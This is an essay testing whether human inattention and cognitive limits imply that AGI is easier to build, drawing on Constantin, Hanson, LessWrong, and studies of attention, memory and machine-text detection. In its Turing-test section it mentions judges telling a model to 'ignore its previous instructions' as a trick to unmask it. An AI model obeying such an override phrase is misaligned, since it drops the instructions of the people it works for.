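# Do Human Cognitive Limits Show That General Intelligence Is Easy to Achieve? The Argument and What It Implies for AGI Timelines

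## The argument from human limits, and where it came from

According to the argument from human limits, artificial general intelligence (AGI) may be easier to build than expected, and may arrive sooner, because human intelligence is itself limited. General intelligence is the ability to handle, or learn to handle, a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Someone who can cook, drive, fill in a tax form and learn a new card game from its rules has it, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it can only do arithmetic. AGI is a machine with general intelligence at about the human level, such as a single system that could keep a firm's books and then learn to route its delivery vans. People are often inattentive, and even at their most attentive they can take in only a little at once, so the human level may be lower than it looks.

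Several writers supplied parts of this reasoning, and some stopped well short of the conclusion. The part about inattention comes mainly from Sarah Constantin's *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (February 2019), an essay about machine-written text.

### Text that survives skimming

The machine was GPT-2, a language model that the AI company OpenAI had just announced. A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to appear at a given place in a text. It learns from a huge stock of human writing: the program guesses a hidden word, compares its guess with the real one, and adjusts its internal numbers to do better next time. Stanford HAI's *How AI Systems Use Mad Libs to Teach Themselves Grammar*, an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, likens the procedure to billions of rounds of a fill-in-the-blank game. In GPT-2's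 case the blank is always the next word. To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability it gives to a whole passage is therefore a product,

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". No separate step checks whether the passage is true or hangs together. Consistency gets in only so far as consistent text is also likely text.

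OpenAI published some samples that it admitted were cherry-picked. They all looked normal to Constantin when she skimmed them. One read like a real news story about stolen nuclear material, and another like a mediocre student's homework on the Civil War. They stopped making sense when she read them with focus.

In the sample that imitates a press release about a newly discovered population of unicorns, a scientist names the animals Ovid's Unicorn after "their distinctive horn", but the next sentence calls them "four-horned". A reader who skims sees scientist, horn, silver-white and unicorn, and notices nothing wrong, because catching the contradiction requires comparing the singular "horn" with "four-horned". The name is wrong too, since Ovid was a Roman poet and his name has nothing to do with horns. Later, the text suggests that the unicorns came from a human mating with a unicorn, which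 doesn't explain where the first unicorn came from.

A second sample imitates *The Lord of the Rings*. Aragorn draws his sword and the battle is over. As the company marches out, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Each phrase is stock fantasy prose, but together they describe dusk falling in the morning.

Other samples contain errors that take some knowledge to spot. In one, scientists rebuild John F. Kennedy's brain from tissue taken from his chest, and a human brain measures about one and a half cubic centimetres, roughly a thousandth of the true figure. The subtlest error is in a sample that imitates OpenAI's own prose. It describes language systems that need no training data for particular tasks, then continues with "That is", as if restating the point, and describes a system with no explicit rules for producing text. A program could easily have one of these properties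 without the other. Many people write sentences like that, which is part of why the error is easy to miss.

People catch such faults through effortful attention, which is deliberate, sustained focus on the content of a task, as opposed to skimming or acting from habit. They use it when they check a restaurant bill line by line or read a lease before signing. Inattention is the failure to apply it to something one could attend to. A reader is inattentive when they reach the bottom of a page with no idea what was on it, as is a driver who sets out for the shops but takes the usual turn to work.

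Constantin caught herself switching between the two. She read a sample about Spanish history with interest and found it obviously absurd. Video games bore her, so her eyes glazed over during a sample about them, and the text seemed fine. She proposed using GPT-2 to test one's own level of attention. She also knew a few people who found nothing odd in the samples even when asked to look for flaws. This fits poorly with the essay's title, because people who look for errors and find none aren't obviously failing to concentrate. They may lack skill, or there may be a limit to how much anyone can check at once. Her evidence comes from introspection and a few acquaintances, so psychologists' controlled experiments on inattentive readers carry more weight.

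Her best-known line is that OpenAI had achieved the ability to pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot". In the version of the test usually credited to Alan Turing, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. She means that a judge who skims would not notice anything wrong. She reports no formal trial, and the samples were not conversations.

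In that sentence, the person on autopilot is the one judging the text. Inattentive readers could fail to spot machine text without thinking the way the machine does. Constantin does believe something like the stronger claim, that inattentive people think as the machine does. Her essay's title implies it, and in a reply to a reader below the essay she writes that unfocused humans "are probably doing something very similar to a bot". The samples alone cannot establish that, because they show only what readers accept. For evidence about what people produce, she turned to an older blog post.

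### Hanson on babbling

That post is Robin Hanson's *Better Babblers* (2017). Hanson, an economist, suggests thinking of the ability to write as knowledge of how words correlate, and sorting that knowledge by order. At the lowest order, a writer knows only which words are common. At the next, the writer knows which word tends to follow a given word, then which tends to follow a given pair, and so on. If the text so far is "how is your mother's", a writer who looks only at the last word can hardly narrow down the next one, since almost anything can belong to a mother, but a writer who looks at all four can guess "illness" or "health". A writer can also choose each new word by weighing what several orders suggest. The scheme also works at larger scales, such as choosing what kind of sentence or chapter should follow the last one. Hanson extends it to music, paintings, computer programs and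 mathematical theorems.

A program can learn low-order correlations by counting frequencies in a large collection of text. Simple statistical models capture somewhat higher orders, and the machine learning of 2017 captured still higher ones where it had enough data, which Hanson had been told meant roughly ten million examples per category. He thinks this is enough for some problems, including many games with well-defined rules, many physical tasks that a computer can simulate exactly, and some kinds of translation. For many others he thinks it is "far from enough to achieve human level proficiency", because people's knowledge of them partly consists of deep structures that no collection of low-order correlations captures well.

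Hanson claims that people often do without the deep structures as well. After eighteen years of grading essays, he thinks that the median student mostly learns which words go together and which combinations have pleasant associations. When an exam question has one answer by deep structure and a different answer by association, most students usually get it wrong. In economics, for example, a student who has learned that "higher price" goes with "fewer sales" will struggle with a question about a market in which a rush of new buyers raises both price and sales. Hanson calls talk that relies mostly on low-order correlations "babbling", and he finds it in polite conversation, in inspirational TED talks, and in public intellectuals who discuss quantum mechanics without understanding it.

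The GPT-2 samples fit this picture rather well. "Silver-white" goes with "unicorn", and "the day turned to dusk" is a familiar phrase. The links between neighbouring words are good, and the contradictions appear only when a reader compares parts of the text with each other or with the world.

Constantin quotes Hanson at length, says she does not think he is exaggerating, and adds her own observations. She had interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, but the vast majority could not solve a simple math problem, and those who could had seemed no brighter in conversation. She had also taught schoolteachers who were witty and warm but, as she specified in a reply, generally could not add fractions. She concludes that reasoning ability does not affect the impression a person makes in casual conversation. If she is right, casual conversation is a poor test of reasoning ability in people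 or machines.

Several of Constantin's readers disagreed. One recalled sensing how bright new classmates were within a day or so of meeting them, and said that these impressions matched the results, with a few big misses, when a school later sorted its pupils by what amounted to an IQ test. But the reader warned that memory can be selective. A second reader weakly agreed that intelligence shows in conversation, and Constantin conceded that her own experience was probably less universal than she had assumed. Another reader argued that most people treat mathematics as an isolated skill, used only in mathematical settings, and that failing at it is little evidence about their general intelligence. In that reader's view, most people, unlike GPT-2, do have a single connected model of the world, but fitting complicated subjects into it is hard work. Constantin answered that she had meant arithmetic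 and the ability to follow a chain of argument, both of which she counts among the abilities that distinguish humans from almost all other mammals.

Most people taking an exam are trying, not running on autopilot. So the exam results, the strongest evidence in Hanson's post, reflect inattention less than they reflect what people have learned and how far they can reason with it. Hanson also gives no counts. His phrase "most students usually" is a teacher's impression, though it is based on eighteen years of essays.

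### What Constantin did not claim

Neither writer forecasts AGI. Hanson expects machines to get slowly better at babbling, and people to respond by talking in ways machines cannot yet copy, such as in-jokes and highly personal styles. Constantin worries that deception and fake news will be easy to produce. She hopes people will learn from machine text to treat a passage they did not understand as one they never read, instead of assuming it must be true.

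She also says that GPT-2 did not write as well as a person, and that OpenAI had not claimed it did. She hypothesized that machine learning could already do effortless pattern recognition, while effortful attention, which includes explicit reasoning, was "generally beyond ML's current capabilities". That was a judgement about early 2019, and later systems have made it much harder to defend. At the time, it was a reason to doubt that AGI would arrive soon. If machines match people only when people aren't concentrating, they still lack whatever people do when they concentrate. She gives no estimate of how hard that would be to build.

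The title makes a stronger claim than most of the essay, and critics object that it commits a category error by treating a temporary state as a lasting ability.

### A forum comment from 2015

The idea that people might fall short of general intelligence, and that this might help engineers, is older than GPT-2. It appears in the comments on *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a 2015 post by a contributor called Squark on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. The setting is odd because Squark was arguing that AGI may be too hard to design.

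Squark calls AGI a "magic wand" because anyone with a problem could hand it to the AGI, and argues that mathematics tends to rule out methods that good. Squark treats designing an AGI as a search through all possible programs for one that scores high on some measure of intelligence. The difficulty of this search, Squark conjectures, grows exponentially with the length of the program. Evolution did produce intelligent people, but Squark attributes that to luck. In an infinite universe, the argument goes, even a very improbable event happens somewhere, and only there is anyone around to notice. On this view, engineers would have to copy from the brain to build an AGI.

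A reader whom Squark addresses as Daniel asked for a strict definition of general intelligence. The reader wrote that if it means the ability to solve all solvable problems with limited resources, it is not clear that people have it, since Squark's own post suggests that they may be unable to create AGI. If people lack it, "creating an artificial human-level intelligence might be easier than creating an AGI."

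The comment is two sentences long and hedged with conditionals and a "might". It also depends on a very demanding definition of general intelligence, which the LessWrong reference entry *general intelligence* rejects. According to that entry, general intelligence does not imply an ability to solve every kind of cognitive problem, and the phrase marks how much more widely applicable human intelligence is than a chimpanzee's. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, also treats generality as a matter of degree. On its account, one mind is more general than another if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, so a human is more general than a fruit fly, though according to the page nobody has a mature formal theory of this.

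Squark answered Daniel with a loose definition, "efficient cross domain optimization", and a strict one, roughly the ability to solve the average problem efficiently. The average is taken over a Solomonoff ensemble, a collection of possibilities weighted toward those that a short program can describe. The strict definition is close to universal intelligence, the ability to act well across all computable environments, which is a far stronger notion than general intelligence. This definition makes intelligence a matter of degree, so the question becomes how high people score rather than whether they "have" general intelligence. Daniel's point still holds, because a machine with a human score may be easier to build than one with a much higher score. But the much higher score may be intractable, so a machine with a human score could be easier to build and still be very hard.

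### The argument in six steps

Put in order, the pieces make the following argument, which later sections test.

1. People are often inattentive, and while they are inattentive they do not show general intelligence. This is Constantin's contribution, and Hanson's remarks on small talk and punditry support it.

2. Even attentive people are tightly limited. The main limit here is bounded attention, the cap on how much a person can attend to and hold in mind at once, even when trying. Most people who multiply 47 by 86 in their heads lose hold of 3,760 while they work out 282. More effort cures inattention, but it does not remove this cap. A participant in the 2015 discussion offered a picture of it: the human brain contains something like a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, except that the brain's version is slow and noisy and has "a very short tape" to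 write on. The same participant thought that it works well enough, together with the brain's more specialised abilities, to do what no other animal can. Roman Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further and denies that humans are general intelligences at all.

3. People are nonetheless the standard. *Technical Insights*, a column from the AI teaching company DeepLearning.AI, defines AGI as a system that can learn any mental task "that a typical human can". Yampolskiy reports that writers use "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably, and thinks them wrong to do so. The *general intelligence* entry also warns against merging the two, for a different reason: a machine might be highly general and still weaker than a person.

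4. So the standard is lower than it looks. Constantin comes nearest to this when she writes that a machine does not need human intelligence to produce a style that fools people who are not concentrating. Her remark concerns the standard for seeming intelligent, however, and the argument needs a claim about the standard for being so.

5. A lower standard is easier for a machine to meet. Daniel's comment belongs here, and others in the same discussion made the point more directly. One replied to Squark that humans "aren't magic wands", so obstacles to building a magic wand need not stand in the way of a human-level machine. Another observed that for many problems with no known fast exact solution, programs quickly find good approximate ones, and that human-level AGI does not require the most intelligent program possible. A third participant took the opposite view. The ideal general problem-solver,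 this person claimed, fits into a few hundred lines of code, whereas the particular, less general intelligence of people, with its eyesight, language, humour and status games, is extremely hard to program. Others replied that the short program would run far too slowly to be of any use. The exchange still leaves a real difficulty for this step, because a less general target could be the harder one to build.

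6. So one should expect AGI sooner. Constantin and Hanson do not draw this conclusion. One reader of Constantin's essay did connect GPT-2 with timelines, that is, with forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The reader divided general intelligence into perception, action and reasoning, and placed GPT-2 on the first level only. If larger statistical models could supply the other two levels, AGI would come sooner, in perhaps 75 years; the reader doubted that they could, and leaned towards a later date. Both forecasts depend on what statistical models can learn, and neither depends on how attentive people are.

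## What people miss when they are not paying attention

Step 1 of the argument is that people are often inattentive and that they don't show general intelligence when they are. Psychologists have plenty of data on the first claim. The evidence on the second comes mostly from experiments in which people fail to notice something, and a failure to notice can have more than one cause.

A reader who reports nothing odd in the GPT-2 sample where the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk may not have been paying attention. She may also have paid attention but lacked the skill to notice the error, like a learner of English who isn't sure what "dusk" means. If the text came from a better writer than GPT-2, it might contain no error to find. Only inattention would support step 1, so the value of each experiment depends on how well it rules out the other two explanations.

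### How often the mind is elsewhere

People often repeat that the mind wanders for almost half of waking life. The figure comes from *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (Killingsworth and Gilbert, 2010), which used an iPhone app to question 2,250 adults at random moments of the day. In 46.9% of the samples, participants said they were thinking about something other than what they were doing. The share was at least 30% during every activity except making love. The participants were iPhone owners willing to answer such questions, most of them American, with an average age of 34.

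A yes-or-no question about mind-wandering is crude, because someone who is stirring soup and half planning tomorrow has to pick one answer. To measure how much the wording matters, Seli, Beaty and colleagues (2018), in *How pervasive is mind wandering, really?*, messaged undergraduates ten times a day for a week and randomly assigned each student one of two questions. The 108 students who got a yes-or-no question reported mind-wandering 40% of the time, close to the earlier figure. The other 107 chose among five levels, from completely focused on the activity to completely focused on something else. Counting anything short of complete focus on the activity as mind-wandering gives a rate of 60%. Counting only complete focus on something else gives 12%, and the cut-offs in between give 37% and 21%.

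Seli and colleagues conclude that looking for a single number is misleading. Their own data are also incomplete, because the students answered only about 30 of the 70 messages on average, and nobody knows what they were doing when they didn't answer. Still, partial inattention looks very common and complete inattention much rarer.

These findings don't show that a wandering mind is thinking unintelligently. Killingsworth and Gilbert point out that the ability to think about what isn't happening allows people to learn, reason and plan. A man who plans a house move while washing the dishes isn't paying attention to the dishes, but planning the move takes general intelligence. Experience sampling, as psychologists call this method, records that attention has left the task but not the quality of the thinking that replaced it.

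### Missing a gorilla

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while paying attention to something else. In the most famous demonstration, Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, showed people a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in black. Each viewer silently counted one team's passes. Partway through, either a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked among the players for five seconds. Of the 192 viewers whose data the researchers kept, 46% did not report her, and increasingly direct questions made almost no difference. Some versions of the video overlaid half-transparent films, which made everything harder to see, but a third of viewers also missed her in ordinary footage.

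Viewers noticed the intruder less often when the counting was harder. When they kept a single count, 64% noticed it, compared with 45% when they kept separate counts of bounced and thrown passes. *Blinded by the load*, a review of research on attention and awareness, reports a similar effect for people who tracked moving letters while an unexpected cross travelled over the screen. In that task, 71% noticed the cross when the letters moved slowly and 32% when they moved fast. Noticing also depended on what viewers were looking for. Those who counted the black team's passes noticed the black gorilla 58% of the time, compared with 27% for those who counted the white team's.

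The viewers in the gorilla experiment were concentrating, although people tend to cite it as an example of not paying attention. Simons and Chabris discarded anyone who admitted losing count, and among the rest, those who noticed the intruder had not counted much worse than those who didn't. In an earlier version by the psychologist Ulric Neisser and a colleague, people who watched without counting always saw the umbrella woman. Casual viewers noticed more than those making an effort, the opposite of what step 1 would predict. The gorilla experiment therefore belongs with bounded attention, in step 2. Forewarning also doesn't remove the problem. In *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, Simons describes a 2010 sequel in which viewers watched so hard for the gorilla that they overlooked other unexpected events.

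Later work also suggests that "blindness" is too strong a word. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, ran five online experiments with about 25,000 people. In the first, people judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line also appeared. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told everyone there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had reported noticing nothing, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If some of them knew the answer and the rest guessed, a little over a quarter must have known.

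Why would people deny seeing something they could locate? To find out, Nartker and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect a thing from how willing they are to say that they did. Let H be the share of people who say yes when there was something to see, and F the share who say yes when there was nothing. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Then

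sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), and bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

In the fifth experiment the hit rate H was 0.71 and the false-alarm rate F about 0.07, so z(H) is about 0.55 and z(F) about −1.45. That gives a sensitivity of roughly 2.0 and a bias of 0.45. A bias above zero means that people lean towards "no" whether or not anything was there, perhaps because they don't trust a faint impression or don't want to seem distracted from the main task. The method describes only the group and can't identify which individuals saw the line. But the bias is a reason for caution about any study that relies on people reporting what they noticed, including Constantin's informal one. Her acquaintances who found nothing odd in the GPT-2 samples might have sensed something and not mentioned it.

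### Moses on the ark

Reading is closer to the case Constantin had in mind. In the classic experiment on it, reported in *From Words to Meaning*, Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

The design rules out some simple explanations for why people missed the error in the question. Participants had the knowledge to catch it, and they knew in advance that some questions might be faulty. They also read the questions aloud, so they had not skipped the name. Even when Reder and Kusbit (1991) had people study the correct facts shortly beforehand, many still fell for the distorted questions.

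The Moses illusion is poor evidence about people who aren't paying attention, because the participants were trying and still didn't compare every word with what they knew. Reder and Kusbit propose that readers match a question to memory only roughly and accept a match that is close enough. Moses is close enough to Noah because both are Old Testament patriarchs with a famous story about water. People catch the mistake when Noah is replaced by Richard Nixon, who is not a close match. It is harder to say whether the readers went by meaning or by mere association, because someone who relied only on the low-order correlations that Hanson describes would also accept "Moses" near "ark" and reject "Nixon".

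### When readers lose the thread

To isolate inattention, a researcher needs errors that the same reader catches at one moment and misses at another. Schad, Nuthmann and Engbert (2012) came closest to this in *Your mind wanders weakly, your mind wanders deeply*. They planted errors in texts and tracked people's eyes as they read under conditions likely to make the mind wander. Readers were more likely to miss errors that required understanding the passage than errors they could detect from the look of a word.

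The eye-tracking data matter most here. Readers normally look longer at a rare word than at a common one because they are working out what it means. Before they overlooked an error, word frequency and other features of the text had less influence on how long they looked at each word. The signs of inattention therefore preceded the miss, in people who could catch such errors at other times. Schad and colleagues argue that inattention comes in degrees: in a weak lapse readers still recognise words but lose the sense of the passage, and in a deep lapse they also recognise words less well. Constantin says that when she skimmed, she took in style and evocative words but missed the contradictions, which sounds like a weak lapse.

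*Eye movements during mindless reading*, by Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler (2010), also found that readers' eyes responded less to the words while their minds were elsewhere. A meta-analysis, *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, cites research that puts mind-wandering at around 20–40% of reading time. It also describes a "cascade" theory, in which a reader whose attention has drifted processes the words less fully, which weakens their understanding of the sentences and, in turn, of the whole text.

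In *Mind wandering in text comprehension under dual-task conditions*, Dixon and Li (2013) interrupted readers to ask whether they were on task. Those who said they were on task remembered the text better. When readers also had to look for the letter "e", being on task improved only their unaided recall, not their multiple-choice scores. There is also some evidence that training reduces lapses of attention. Zanesco, Smallwood and colleagues (2016) followed people through intensive meditation courses and found fewer lapses in a reading task that required them to spot inconsistencies of meaning.

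These experiments are the best support for step 1. Inattentive readers lose the ability to check whether a text makes sense sooner than they lose the ability to recognise words. But the experiments used texts with deliberately planted errors, and a machine-written text may not have any.

### Telling machine text from human text

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 people from a crowdwork site to read five passages each (stories, local news or recipes) and judge whether a human or a machine had written them. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, about chance, when it was its successor, GPT-3. They called about half of their judgments definite with either model, so their confidence barely dropped when their accuracy did.

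The GPT-2 result fits Constantin's worry. She found samples from GPT-2 absurd when she read them closely, yet ordinary readers could barely tell its text from human writing. But the result isn't clear evidence that those readers weren't paying attention. The passages stopped soon after the hundredth word, which left less room for a contradiction than OpenAI's longer samples did. The readers earned $1.25 for the whole task, so they had a reason to hurry. In a sample of 150 explanations from the GPT-3 trials, comments on form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as comments on content, and readers can judge form while skimming. Yet some readers also believed that machines have terrible grammar, which reflects a lack of knowledge rather than inattention.

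Clark and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by training 1,170 new readers. They told some to look for repetition and false statements and not to rely on grammar or style. They gave others practice passages with the answers explained, or pairs of human and machine passages to compare. The best of these methods raised accuracy to 55%. Accuracy would probably have improved more if the main obstacle had been that readers didn't think about content, though the written instructions were easy to ignore. More likely, a few minutes of training doesn't teach the skill, or many of GPT-3's hundred-word passages had nothing wrong with them, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

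A judge can learn more from a conversation than from a fixed passage, because the judge can ask questions. Early results with GPT-4 were already close to chance. In a public online test, Jones and Bergen (2023, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*) found that the best version passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In their later controlled test (2024, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*), the figures were 54% and 67%. In both tests, the judge spoke to one partner at a time.

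In the harder version of the Turing test, the judge chats with a person and a machine side by side and then chooses which is human. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers playing games of up to five minutes. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 was chosen 56% of the time. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was chosen only 23% of the time, so the judges could recognise a bad imitation.

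Inattention explains little of GPT-4.5's 73% win rate with the persona. The judges knew that one of the two was a machine, and their only task was to identify it. A judge who paid no attention would have to guess, which would give a rate of 50%. A rate well above 50% means that the judges noticed a real difference between the two and misinterpreted it. That difference seems to have been one of manner, because without the persona GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games against judges from the same pool.

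Most judges didn't test what Constantin would have wanted. They made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in 12%. The median game had eight messages, which gives a good model little chance to contradict itself. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or tried a known trick, such as telling the other party to ignore its previous instructions. Constantin said in 2019 that a machine could pass against humans on autopilot. In a short chat, a machine can now pass against attentive humans too.

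Skill is the remaining possible explanation, but results from the Turing tests are mixed. In the 2023 test, judges who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting the machine. In the 2025 test, Jones and Bergen found that judges who knew about language models or often used chatbots were not consistently better across the two groups.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), a study of written articles, isolates skill much better. Nine freelancers read non-fiction articles, judged whether a person or a model had written each one, and wrote a paragraph to justify each verdict, partly to ensure that they read the text. The first batch had 30 human articles and 30 by GPT-4o on the same topics. Four of the readers rarely or never used language models for writing. They flagged 56.7%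 of the machine articles and about half of the human ones, so they were more or less guessing, though with high confidence. The five who often used models for writing flagged 92.7% of the machine articles and only 3–4% of the human ones. Over 300 articles, including some by other models and some reworked to avoid detection, the majority vote of those five was wrong once.

Both groups had to read closely enough to give reasons for their answers, so attention is unlikely to account for the gap. Familiarity with the models' writing patterns is a better explanation. The practised readers recognised overused words such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that human reporters repeat "says" where models tend to use "notes" or "explains". The other readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine, and expected people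 to have better grammar than models, when the reverse is true.

These are mostly habits of style rather than contradictions like a unicorn with four horns. A reader may check such an article line by line and find no contradictions, even though a machine wrote it. Close reading is presumably still necessary, but it seems to give little help in spotting coherent machine text to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

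The study is small, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five practised readers because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top scorer. Individual results also varied more than the majority vote shows. One of the five caught only 16.7% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none after the researchers had made the model's articles sound more human. All the models date from 2024, so the same giveaways may not work on the systems of 2026.

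### Do skimmers repair the text?

A reader who misses an error may still have understood the text, according to one reply to Constantin's essay. Most readers pass over a doubled "the" because they correct it without noticing. The reply suggested that the same thing happens with meaning, so that someone who skims a half-contradictory text builds a picture of the world that is more consistent than the text itself. On this view, people have a sensible model of the world for language to feed into, and GPT-2 didn't really have one.

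Others in the discussion recognised the experience. One had blamed the nonsense in the samples on a sloppy writer. Another described guessing what the author must have meant for the words to make sense, and compared this to saving the food from a pan that has burned at the bottom.

If this is right, GPT-2 wrote a contradiction and the human reader removed it, which is a very different task. Skimming would then use understanding, and Constantin would be wrong, at least about readers, that unfocused people are probably doing something very similar to a bot.

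Psycholinguists have a mathematical version of the idea. Edward Gibson and colleagues (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, treat a reader as someone who receives a message over a bad line and has to work out what the sender meant. For a possible meaning m and the words w on the page,

P(m | w) ∝ P(m) × P(w | m).

The first factor on the right is how plausible the meaning is, and the second is how likely a writer with that meaning was to produce those words, including by mistake. For example, "The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle received the daughter. Many readers understand that the daughter received the candle, because that is far more plausible and the writer only had to leave out the word "to". Gibson and colleagues found that readers made such corrections more often when the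 surrounding sentences contained obvious errors. Someone who thinks a careless person wrote GPT-2's text has the same reason to treat its errors as slips and infer a plausible meaning.

In *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension*, Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002) offer a less flattering theory, that people often work out only as much of a sentence's meaning as the task requires. Their evidence includes sentences such as "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib". Grammatically, Anna dressed herself, but many readers say afterwards that she dressed the baby. Their first impression survives even after the later words have ruled it out. They move on with a rough, partly wrong idea of the scene, without having repaired anything.

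In both theories the reader uses meaning, but the theories differ on how much of it the reader ends up with. Researchers could test this by asking people who have just skimmed the unicorn sample how many horns the animals had. A reader who repaired the text should answer "one" without hesitation, whereas a reader with only a good-enough version may have no idea. The Moses illusion fits either theory, since the answer "two" comes from the story of Noah, and a reader could reach that story by replacing Moses with Noah or without ever settling who was on the ark.

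Neither theory applies to a reader in a deep lapse, whose eyes travel down the page but hardly respond to the words. Very little meaning gets in, so there is nothing to repair. Step 1 is more plausible for this state than for skimming, because a skimmer still uses a good deal of knowledge about the world. But deep lapses are also rarer than skimming, if the 12% that Seli and colleagues found for complete absorption in something else is any guide, and the reader may be thinking intelligently about whatever distracted them.

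## Why attention is limited, and what its limits show about ability

The gorilla experiment supports step 2 of the argument, that people are tightly limited even when they concentrate. Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured such limits and found small numbers. But a small number need not mean a weak mind, because the number depends on what the researchers counted and how much reason people had to try.

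### Four items at a time

Working memory holds information while someone is using it, such as the quantities in a recipe while a cook weighs the ingredients. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested a limit of about seven items, and in 2001 Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because people can remember more by grouping items into "chunks". The string 911 007 101 123, an example from *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, has twelve digits, but anyone who recognises the emergency number and James Bond's code number has only four chunks to remember.

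Cowan's figure of 4 ± 1 items comes from experiments that leave little room for grouping or for help from long-term memory, according to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that Chen and Cowan later kept people from silently rehearsing the words they had to remember. Participants then recalled about three chunks however long the list was, and a well-learned pair of words took up no more room than a single word.

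The limit also varies with the material. People can recall about eight digits or six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. Psychologists still disagree about what sets the limit. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* contrasts the common view, that attention can keep only a few chunks active, with Alan Baddeley's theory of several specialised stores.

Step 2 is therefore right about the unaided mind, but the limit on the number of chunks doesn't limit how much each chunk can contain. An experienced accountant can hold "depreciation" as one item, while a beginner needs a paragraph. People also write things down, so the "very short tape" of the 2015 discussion describes a person without paper. Someone who can't multiply 47 by 86 in their head will probably get the answer, 4,042, with a pencil.

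### Ten bits per second

A more dramatic estimate comes from Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, who put the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To measure a person's rate, they pick a task, ask how unpredictable the person's actions are, and subtract the part of the unpredictability that is only noise:

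I = H(A) − H(A | C).

Here H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do in the next second, and H(A | C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. If the performance is flawless, H(A | C) is zero.

A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes the typist's rate about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

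People are also slow at taking in information when they don't have to move, so slow fingers don't explain the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. The record for memorising ones and zeros over five minutes is equivalent to 5 bits per second.

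The figure of 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 bits per second to 30–50 for recognising objects. Their list includes 39 for speech, which they think is too high because it ignores much of the redundancy in language. The differences between these rates are tiny compared with the roughly 1.6 billion bits per second that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit.

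Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but noted that the estimated rate could be much higher if it included unconscious processes such as walking, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). The estimate omits these processes because of how it measures information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder doesn't. The corrections that keep a typist upright don't change the text either, so the estimate excludes them.

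A bigger problem with using the figure as a measure of intelligence is that it counts the choices people make and ignores the thinking behind them. A chess player who spends five minutes choosing among 32 legal moves produces at most 5 bits, or one bit a minute, though the choice may take difficult reasoning. A supermarket scanner reads about 40 bits from a barcode in a fraction of a second, but it isn't generally intelligent. A low rate is therefore poor evidence that people lack general intelligence.

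### What the slowness says about building a mind

Nobody knows why the rate is so low. Zheng and Meister reject the common suggestion that neurons are noisy and the brain has to average over many of them, since a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. They trace much of the puzzle to the fact that people think about one thing at a time. Guests at a party follow one conversation, and chess grandmasters examine one line of moves after another, although examining many at once would help.

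The limit on attention may have an evolutionary cause. The first nervous systems probably steered animals towards food, and an animal can be in only one place and move in only one direction at a time. If human thought reuses that machinery, it may have inherited the restriction. Zheng and Meister point out that this account doesn't explain which part of the brain imposes the limit. Psychologists often speak of a bottleneck or a limited resource without saying what the resource is.

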